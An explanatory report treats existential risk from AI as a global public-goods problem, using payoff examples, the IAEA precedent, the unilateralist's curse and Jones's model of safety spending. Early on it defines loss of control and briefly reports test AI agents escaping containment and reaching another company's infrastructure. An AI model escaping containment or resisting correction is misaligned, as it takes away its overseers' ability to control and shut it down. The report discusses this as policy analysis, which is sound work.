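# Existential Risk from AI as a Collective-Action Problem, and the Limits of the IAEA as a Model

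## The public-goods problem and the proposal for an IAEA-style agency

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Protection against such a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people and governments that had contributed nothing to it. Economists call such a benefit a public good and generally expect the world to supply too little of it. A common proposed remedy is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons.

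### What the risk is, and who builds the systems

People who write about existential risk from AI usually have two dangers in mind. One is catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or disabling power grids. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026) that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a joint text in November 2026 that covers testing for both dangers.

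Experts disagree about whether either danger could end in extinction. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, sets out the common objection that Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated what nuclear weapons do, while nothing comparable has demonstrated an existential threat from AI. The evidence so far is on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The episode is good evidence that containment can fail, but only weak evidence about extinction. The economic argument holds even if the probability of extinction is low,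 as long as reducing the risk is worth more to the world as a whole than it costs.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the firms that build them. Private companies build nearly all of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, rivals in China, and a few elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a July 2023 speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, that this leading role for the private sector "has few parallels in other strategic technologies". Firms decide how much to spend on safety, and states decide what to require of the firms on their territory. Since an international agency would deal mainly with states, the basic argument is easiest to follow with states as the actors.

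### Public goods, free riding and externalities

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that the provider cannot shut anyone out. A sandwich is neither. A film on a subscription service is non-rival, since a million people can watch the same file, but it is excludable, since the service can lock out anyone who does not pay. Protection from an AI catastrophe is both non-rival and non-excludable. If the US government averts one, people in Peru are protected too, their protection takes nothing away from people in Ohio, and the US government cannot withhold it from them.

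Protection from existential risk meets the tests for a public good, but AI itself does not, because a firm can restrict access to a powerful model with a password and keep the profits. A single project can therefore produce a private good for its owner and a risk that everyone shares. Safety research, such as a method for keeping models under control, is excludable while a firm keeps it secret and becomes a public good once the firm publishes it.

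Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Within a country, the government deals with free riders by taxing them, which is how countries pay for their armies. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, points out that there is no world government to tax countries. He lists existential risk reduction, carbon abatement and disease eradication among the goods that the world supplies only partially or not at all. He adds that defence against asteroids is also a global public good, but at least one country would probably find it worth paying for alone. A global public good is therefore not necessarily in short supply. That depends on how its cost compares with its value to a single provider.

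Economists also describe the gap in terms of externalities, the costs or benefits of an action that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Buyers who learn of such a fault can punish the manufacturer by choosing another brand. Pedestrians whom the car might hit have no such influence, so the manufacturer has an incentive to spend less on their safety than it is worth.

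Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect the problem to be worse for AI. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would exceed what any firm or insurer could pay, and a firm that cannot lose more than it owns has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight. Future generations cannot sue or switch to a competitor. Askell and colleagues grant that sales, reputation, liability law and regulation already give AI firms some reason to make safe products, but judge these incentives weaker than in other industries. The shortfall should therefore be smallest for everyday faults that customers notice and largest for the rare, enormous harms that concern this report.

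### An example with ten states

Suppose the world consists of ten states, and any of them can buy a unit of safety, such as a year's work by a research team that shares its results with everyone. Each unit costs the buyer 10 and is worth 3 to every state, including the buyer, so the world gets 30 in benefits for an outlay of 10. But a state that buys a unit alone loses 7, so no state buys one alone.

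A state may not be more willing to pay when others are paying too. The table shows the net result for one state, depending on what the other nine do.

| Other states that buy a unit | Result if this state buys | Result if this state does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

When all nine others buy, a state that also buys receives 30 and pays 10, which leaves 20. A state that free rides receives 27 and pays nothing. In every row, buying leaves the state 7 worse off, because its own unit costs it 10 and returns 3. All ten states can work this out, so none of them buys, and each ends up with 0 when it could have had 20.

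This is a ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original, police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. For a public good shared by *n* states, the dilemma arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *c* is the cost of a unit to its provider and *b* is its value to each state. Here *b* is 3, *c* is 10 and *nb* is 30. If a unit were worth 11 to one of the ten states, that state would buy it and the others would benefit for free.

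A government ruling over all ten states could order each of them to pay, and each would be 20 better off. Without one, the states can sign a treaty in which each promises to buy a unit, but each would still gain 7 by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 7 would remove that incentive, provided that the other states could tell who had not paid. This need for detection and penalties is the basic case for an international agency.

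Some collective-action problems are easier to solve than this one. A strict definition, which Askell and colleagues take from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires that each actor does better by defecting regardless of what the others do. They use a looser definition, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each actor believes that it does better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. In the ten-state example, trust does not help, because a self-interested state that fully trusts the other nine to cooperate still prefers 27 to 20. But if a state is skimping on safety only because it expects its rivals to do the same, an agency might be able to change its mind just by providing reliable information about those rivals, without imposing a penalty.

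The example also leaves out features of the real situation, some of which make the problem easier and others harder. Real states differ in size and wealth, and a big one may value safety enough to pay for some of it alone. But a state in the example that refuses to buy gains only the money it saves, whereas an AI firm that spends less on safety may also move faster and overtake its competitors, who then have a reason to cut their own spending. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. They add that it depends on a real advantage in coming first, which they assume and do not claim to have shown.

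### What the IAEA is

Governments created the IAEA in 1957, following US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The IAEA's *History* page describes a dual mission "to promote and control the Atom". The IAEA's Statute authorizes it to help members with research, materials, equipment and training for civil nuclear energy. The agency also runs safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Statute applied these only to what the agency had helped to supply and to activities that states asked it to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged all states without nuclear weapons to put all their fissile material under safeguards, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* recounts. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director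 General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board calls on the offending state to comply and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the members can suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council and individual governments can impose harsher penalties.

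### How the proposal to copy it arose

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" reached a wide public in May 2023. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had already called for an international AI agency, and Senator Dick Durbin asked where such a body would get its authority, since an American regulator would have no say over what came from abroad. Altman conceded that the idea sounded naive but offered a precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA." In the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, Altman says it could work because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive GPUs (the processors that firms use to train AI models) and the power that the United States has over the companies involved. He argued that these would let Washington set standards that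 other countries would need to go along with. His argument holds only for as long as the United States keeps this leverage.

Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects building AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the hardware and processing used to train AI. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a firm deploys a system, and set how securely the firm must guard it. Tracking compute and energy use would help the agency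 find projects above the threshold. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries could follow. It wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave national governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

Some of these powers go well beyond the IAEA's. The IAEA inspects and reports, while the authority OpenAI proposed could tell a firm not to release a product. OpenAI also raised the possibility of a global agreement, backed by the new organization, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The IAEA has no comparable role in setting the pace of civil nuclear technology, and under its Statute it is supposed to speed that technology up. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for the inspections in OpenAI's proposal but a much weaker one for the restrictions.

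Guterres supported the idea within weeks. At a press briefing in June 2023 he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he admired as a "knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* also records his caveats. He said that only member states could create such an agency, and that it was unclear exactly what some AI developers meant when they asked for regulation. The following month he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body, and named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models alongside the IAEA. These organizations do very different jobs. The climate panel, for example, assesses research and does not carry out inspections, so his support for an international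 institution does not clearly amount to an endorsement of nuclear-style inspections. In the same speech Guterres warned that powerful models were already widely available and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". The immediate result was an advisory body, more modest than any of the models he had named. The United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) record its launch in October 2023.

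Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks the precedent is useful but that people draw the wrong lessons from it. Critics of the comparison often argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. She replies that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was, and that states settled it through years of negotiation. They adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. She also notes that Eisenhower had motives besides safety. His proposal helped legitimize nuclear technology despite its risks and draw public attention away from its military side. Röhrlich sees a similar contest for leadership among those now proposing rules for AI, which is a reason to examine who would gain from any given design.

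Guterres revived the question in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight", as The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Nuclear safeguards took much longer to develop. The IAEA put its first facility, a Japanese research reactor, under safeguards in 1959 and carried out its first inspection, of a small reactor in Norway, in 1962, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. That inspection came more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech.

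### What an assessor needs to ask

Anyone designing or judging an agency of this kind needs to answer the following questions in order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which kind of public good is at stake? The world's safety might depend on the largest single effort, on the smallest, or on the total of everyone's efforts.
2. How much safety would each country pay for alone, and how far short of the ideal amount would that leave the world?
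3. When will rivals race, and when will they hold back?
4. Do real people and firms behave as the models predict?
5. What should the agency control? Nuclear inspectors keep track of a physical material, whereas an AI agency would have to choose among chips, models and methods.
6. How could the agency check compliance in a way that the other members would trust?
7. Which states would join, and why?
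8. What would happen after a violation, and how much time would the other states have before the violator acquired the forbidden capability?
9. Which of the institutional designs on offer best fits the answers to the questions above?

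## Decide which kind of public good is at stake

In the ten-state example, every unit of safety adds to a common total, but many public goods work differently. A sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, while one successful vaccine can serve the whole world even if other laboratories fail to find one. The difference determines whether an agency should spend its money on the leaders, the laggards or everyone, and whether it needs much money.

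### How individual efforts combine

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for turning individual contributions into a common supply. Suppose three states make efforts of 8, 5 and 1. The supply of a summed-effort good is the total, 14. The supply of a best-effort good (Hirshleifer's "best-shot") is the largest contribution, 8. The supply of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, 1.

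The economist Scott Barrett uses the same three kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and adds mutual restraint, which depends on states not doing something, and coordination, which depends on their all doing the same thing. The examples and judgments about enforcement below come from a table in Barrett's book, which Wulfsohn reproduces.

| Kind of good | Supply from efforts of 8, 5 and 1 | Barrett's examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
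|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | 14 | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Best effort | 8 | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | 1 | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Mutual restraint | Depends on who abstains | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, test bans | Yes |
| Coordination | Depends on who adopts the standard | Standards for measuring time and for oil tankers | No, but enough states must take part |

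Suppose an agency can pay for one more unit of effort. If the supply of the good is the sum of all states' efforts, the agency should buy the unit wherever it is cheapest. If only the best effort counts, the unit should go to the leading state, which raises the supply to 9. The three states might do better still by pooling all 14 units in one project. But pooling is risky when nobody knows which approach will work. Three independent projects with chances of success of 50%, 30% and 10% have a 68.5% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 50% for the leading project alone.

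For a weakest-link good, the extra unit helps only if it goes to the state that supplies 1. Seven of the leader's 8 units add nothing to the common supply. If the states spread the same 14 units evenly, the common supply would rise from 1 to about 4.7. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones reach a minimum standard. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, sees this as a reason for every country to contribute to the stability and development of all the others.

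According to Barrett's table, neither mutual restraint nor coordination requires states to share costs. But an agency that polices restraint must catch violators, while one that promotes a common standard mainly has to persuade enough states to adopt it.

The temptation to free ride also depends on the type of good. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for summed ones, and worse for best-effort goods. In a weakest-link problem, a state that cuts its effort below everyone else's lowers the supply for itself too, and no other state can make up the difference. In a best-effort problem, only the largest contribution counts, so each state has reason to wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments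 where participants chose in turn.

Asteroid defence is an exception only because the stakes are high enough for one country to pay for it alone. When the stakes are too low for that, small contributions from other countries cannot make up any of the shortfall. Anomaly points out that even a country that would gain from paying may hold back, because its leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay.

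### Sorting the parts of AI safety

One project can contain several kinds of good. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives the example of computer software. A program's correctness can depend on the developer who introduces the bugs, which makes correctness a weakest-link good. The search for vulnerabilities depends on the testers' total effort, and the design depends on the best effort of the system's architect. AI safety is similarly mixed, so an agency has to classify each of its tasks separately.

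**Published safety research** is usually classed as a best-effort good. Wulfsohn puts the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI in this category. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, does the same with breakthroughs such as better methods of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). If this classification is right, a joint laboratory makes sense. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes one, a "Safety Project" that would give researchers exceptional computing resources, engineers and access to models.

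But much safety research consists of many small improvements, so it fits the summed kind better. A published method also protects nobody until developers use it. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, discovery may be a best-effort good while adoption is a weakest-link one. An agency that funded only the laboratory could end up with a research effort of 8 but a protection level of 1.

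**Containment of dangerous models**, which means preventing their escape or theft, is the clearest weakest-link task. It closely resembles securing nuclear materials, which Barrett also classes as a weakest-link task. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to disease surveillance, because unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere, and conclude that every jurisdiction where firms develop or deploy AI needs basic safety and monitoring capabilities. This could be too broad for an agency concerned only with existential risk. Containment depends on a country only if someone there holds a dangerous model or has the means to build one, and at present that is true of few countries. Each copy of a dangerous model's weights, the file of numbers that constitutes it, can add another point of failure, so an agency has reason to limit the number of copies as well as to improve the security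 of the worst-protected one.

**Restraint in development** is a mutual-restraint good by definition, but there is still dispute over how the harm arises and what restraint must cover. If a single system above some threshold could cause a catastrophe, one violator can undo everyone else's restraint, as in a weakest-link problem. If the danger instead grows gradually with the number of powerful systems and the speed of development, each state that holds back reduces the risk a little, as in a summed-effort problem. An agreement could tolerate a few small holdouts in the gradual case but not in the threshold case. Wulfsohn adds a political form of restraint, in which no country uses superintelligent AI to seize the benefits for itself. This would be necessary even if the technical problem were solved.

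The other dispute is whether restraint is a good at all. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about them, or any opinion at all. He argues that the concept applies to outcomes that people everywhere can recognize as beneficial, whatever their moral views, and not to outcomes that a particular moral theory recommends. A government that considers the extinction risk negligible will see only drawbacks in a limit on AI development, and it is not free riding if it declines to join. Researchers who write about competition in AI have a narrower disagreement. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of the research literature, found that they largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions and differ mainly on whether developers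 and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

**Incident reporting**, in which developers disclose failures and near misses, mostly fits the summed kind. Each report adds to what everyone can learn, while the firm that files it bears the embarrassment. But one report may be enough when many systems share a flaw. The survey cites a warning that AI agents built partly from the same components could have common vulnerabilities, in which case the first firm to find and report one would provide most of the benefit to all of them. In either case, one firm's silence does not cancel the value of the other firms' reports, so a scheme can be useful even if only a few firms join at first. Blomquist and colleagues also see strong public-good characteristics in incident-response protocols, because one organization can adopt another's without making it less effective.

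Scholars disagree about how to classify **common test standards**. Barrett classifies technical standards as coordination goods, which are easy to enforce once enough states have joined. Blomquist and colleagues instead classify shared standards for assessing AI safety as a summed effort. They worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

The two views probably describe different parts of a standard. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive ones, where they diverge. Two firms that measure whether a model can help someone design a pathogen both gain from using the same test, since they can then compare results. But if a rule bars them from releasing a model that fails the test, each would gain customers by breaking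 it. An agency can therefore expect agreement to come quickly on how to measure danger and much more slowly on how much danger to allow. Even the measurement needs wide participation. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls for broader access to standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries, so that the standards are legitimate and meet different countries' needs.

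### When sharing safety research has a cost

The Oxford Martin paper distinguishes the good itself, freedom from AI disasters, from the tools that help supply it. Nobody can shut a country out of the good, but tools such as computing hardware, research funding and skilled staff are scarce, and whoever controls them can refuse to share them.

This distinction helps explain why international statements disagree about what the public good is. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, emphasized technical safety measures in September 2024. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy professionals signed the same month, emphasized scientific understanding. A Chinese report from July 2024 emphasized the capability to govern AI.

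Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need advanced AI to work and safety research can make AI more capable. For example, better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) could help developers oversee a system, but also build a more powerful one. The paper lists tasks that developers can separate from capability research, including incident response protocols, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and tools that detect harmful content. It lists others that remain entangled with capability research, including reliability improvements and technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists because some require more sophisticated AI reasoning than others, so an agency could not simply approve "evaluation" as a safe subject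 for sharing.

In the ten-state example, a unit of shared research costs 10 and is worth 3 to each state, or 30 in all. Suppose publishing it also spreads dangerous capabilities, and the added risk harms each state by 2. The net benefit falls to 1 per state, or 10 in all, which only just covers the cost. If the harm is 4, publication leaves every state worse off, even if the research was free.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work between rivals could also leak sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Its example is testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the tests involve information that matters to national security.

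Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could share the main principles of a safety method while protecting sensitive details. The details would then be a club good, meaning that many can use them at once but members can exclude others. This secrecy might leave developers outside the club without the protection, and for a weakest-link task they could be the ones who need it most.

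The paper also identifies risks in its own framing. If governments describe safety as everyone's responsibility, they may dilute the accountability of the few firms and states that create most of the risk. Companies might also invest less in research if they expect to have to give away the results. The paper describes advantages to starting with national and regional rules. Nuclear safety developed this way, with the accident at Three Mile Island leading to improvements in the United States before it influenced international standards. This approach suits containment less well than tasks where each country's effort helps by itself, because a country with excellent rules remains exposed to a lapse elsewhere.

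### The unilateralist's curse

An agency would have to deal with well-meaning people who make mistakes as well as selfish free riders. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. Each actor wants what is best for all and independently estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, most actors may judge correctly and hold back, but the step will still be taken if even one of them wrongly expects it to do good.

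Suppose that each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful act as safe. All of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the harmful act happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, this probability is 5% for one actor, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which each actor has about a 16% chance of error. With four such actors, the probability of the harmful act is about 50%.

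These figures assume that the actors make their errors independently. If all of them relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the probability would stay at 5% no matter how many there were. AI developers read the same research and use some of the same tests, so the true figure is probably between those two cases.

Releasing the weights of a powerful model, or publishing safety research that also advances capabilities, fits this description well. Bostrom and colleagues give a nuclear precedent. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Nuclear safeguards, which track material, would not have stopped the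 publication.

The remedies differ from those for free riding, since the actors already want the common good. They can share evidence before anyone acts. Each actor can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because anyone who finds the act attractive when others do not is probably too optimistic. The required margin rises with the number of actors. A third remedy is to accept a group decision. If five actors with a 5% error rate put the harmful act to a majority vote, at least three must be wrong for it to pass, and the probability falls from 23% to about 0.1%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

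A designer would then have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to take the step can be biased, because others may have judged the step harmful and so never developed the ability. A council of frontier AI developers would have this bias. Requiring unanimity protects against rash permissions, but Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member can block a beneficial act. If each of five members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a justified safety measure, the measure fails 23% of the time.

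Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of deferring to the group. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had needed the approval of colleagues with the same security clearance. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws attention to this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that failures may be less memorable than successes, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some extra unilateral action. The historical record is an even weaker guide to existential risk, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. The case for group decisions is therefore strong for irreversible steps that could be catastrophic and much weaker for ordinary research and product releases.

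### Whether safety is partly a private good

A sceptic could object that AI firms already have good reasons to make their systems safe. Customers want reliable products, and a firm's owners and employees would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. If firms benefit enough from safety to provide it on their own, there is less need for an agency.

Pressure from customers only partly ensures that firms invest enough in safety. According to Askell and colleagues, firms should invest the socially optimal amount in product safety if markets work well and both buyers and firms have perfect information about the harm to expect from a product. But buyers cannot inspect a complex AI model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. They could wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures. Firms may not know how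 dangerous their models are either, and an overconfident firm will spend too little on safety even if it has every incentive to be careful.

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. On this account, the private incentive to sell safe drugs depends partly on public rules. These constraints may not work as well for AI if progress comes in sudden leaps. A firm that gained a huge lead could profit from it before customers had judged its product, and courts could not hold the firm liable after a catastrophe that destroyed their power to enforce a ruling.

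Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts. They have little reason to pay extra to protect its weights from theft, and a customer who wants to build a weapon would prefer a model with no safeguards. An agency can therefore leave much of ordinary reliability to markets and national regulators, and concentrate on containment, misuse and restraint.

The desire to survive is a real motive, but the survival of a firm's own people is a small part of the total benefit of its precautions. A firm that cared only about the lives of its 5,000 employees would count about one in every 1.6 million of the people its precautions protect. Askell and colleagues emphasize that many people who run and work for AI firms care about far more than that, and warn that treating firms as purely selfish can make them so. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that even companies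 that intend to put safety first may face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. And a firm that expects a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway may conclude that holding back would not save anyone, including itself.

The survival motive is much stronger for a government that values the lives of its whole population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even an American government that valued only American lives would count that share of the lives at stake. If the risk is large enough, protecting those lives could justify substantial spending on safety without any treaty.

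## Estimate how much safety each country would pay for alone

A useful benchmark is the amount a country would spend on safety just to protect its own citizens. Free riding can explain why countries stop at that amount when the world would gain from more. But if the whole world spends less than one large country should spend for itself, free riding cannot be the only cause, and a treaty against it will not fix the whole shortfall.

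### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they decide whether a road-safety rule justifies its cost. If each of 10,000 people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI:

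1. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
2. US GDP per person is about $86,000, according to Gilson (2026), so the benefit exceeds a whole year's income.
3. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. Over ten years it comes to about 12%.

The total can exceed a year's income because it pays for protecting the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. It is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

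Jones's other benchmark is Covid-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first but cannot do the same with protection from extinction.

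### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and safety, and who gives no weight to future generations. An extinction risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best choice satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

Here *c* is consumption and *x* is spending on safety. The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar spent on safety, and *βV* is the discounted value of the life that follows. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good as one more dollar of consumption would.

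Jones rearranges this into a product of three numbers:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

The share of income that goes to safety, *s*, is roughly the product of *η*, *δ* and *v*. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The risk is *δ*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*, *s* is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

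In the full model, safety spending has diminishing returns instead of fixed effectiveness. The baseline risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending one year's GDP removes half of this removable risk, which lowers the total to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Jones's results for this baseline and some variations follow.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
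|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |
| Risk of 0.1% (a tenth of the baseline) | 0 |
| Effectiveness a tenth of the baseline | 0 |

He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

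The last two rows of the table show how much the answer depends on guesses about risk and effectiveness. A tenfold cut in either one reduces the answer from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% in the rough product, but to zero in the full model. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of safety spending returns about $3 in the baseline and about 30 cents after a tenfold cut, so even that dollar is not worth spending. A fivefold cut is also enough to reduce the full model's answer to zero.

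The percentages also look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $136,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to mix its units, measuring spending against ten years of income but valuing a life in single years of consumption. Counting the cost over all ten years cuts the return on the first dollar about tenfold, and the baseline spending level falls to zero. Heavy spending is then justified only if the risk is larger or the safety measures are more effective. With a risk of 5% and the other values unchanged, the corrected equation gives 8.3% of GDP.

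### How effective the spending has to be

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, and guesses vary widely. Jones assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove a quarter of the risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a single AI firm that moves computing power from customers to safety research. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Gan calls this a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, not an estimate.

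A government can avoid some of this guesswork by asking how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers their risk of death by 3 in a million. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk were 1%, that would mean removing about one-eleventh of it.

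The first condition is easy to believe, because a small research field can usually fund its best ideas first. Jones's baseline does not quite meet it, but his formula makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth. The second condition is much harder to judge, because it requires enough useful work to spend $310 billion a year on. The value-of-life argument therefore supports a large increase to a small budget more firmly than it supports any particular share of GDP.

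### How much the world spends now

Data on actual AI safety spending are poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a pseudonymous forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. The figure probably leaves out much of what AI firms spend internally. Anthropic's share-sale filing reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but the company does not disclose how it divides the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In Gan's model, a firm devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. If Anthropic did the same, it would have spent about $450 million on safety in those six months, several times the estimate for the whole world in 2024.

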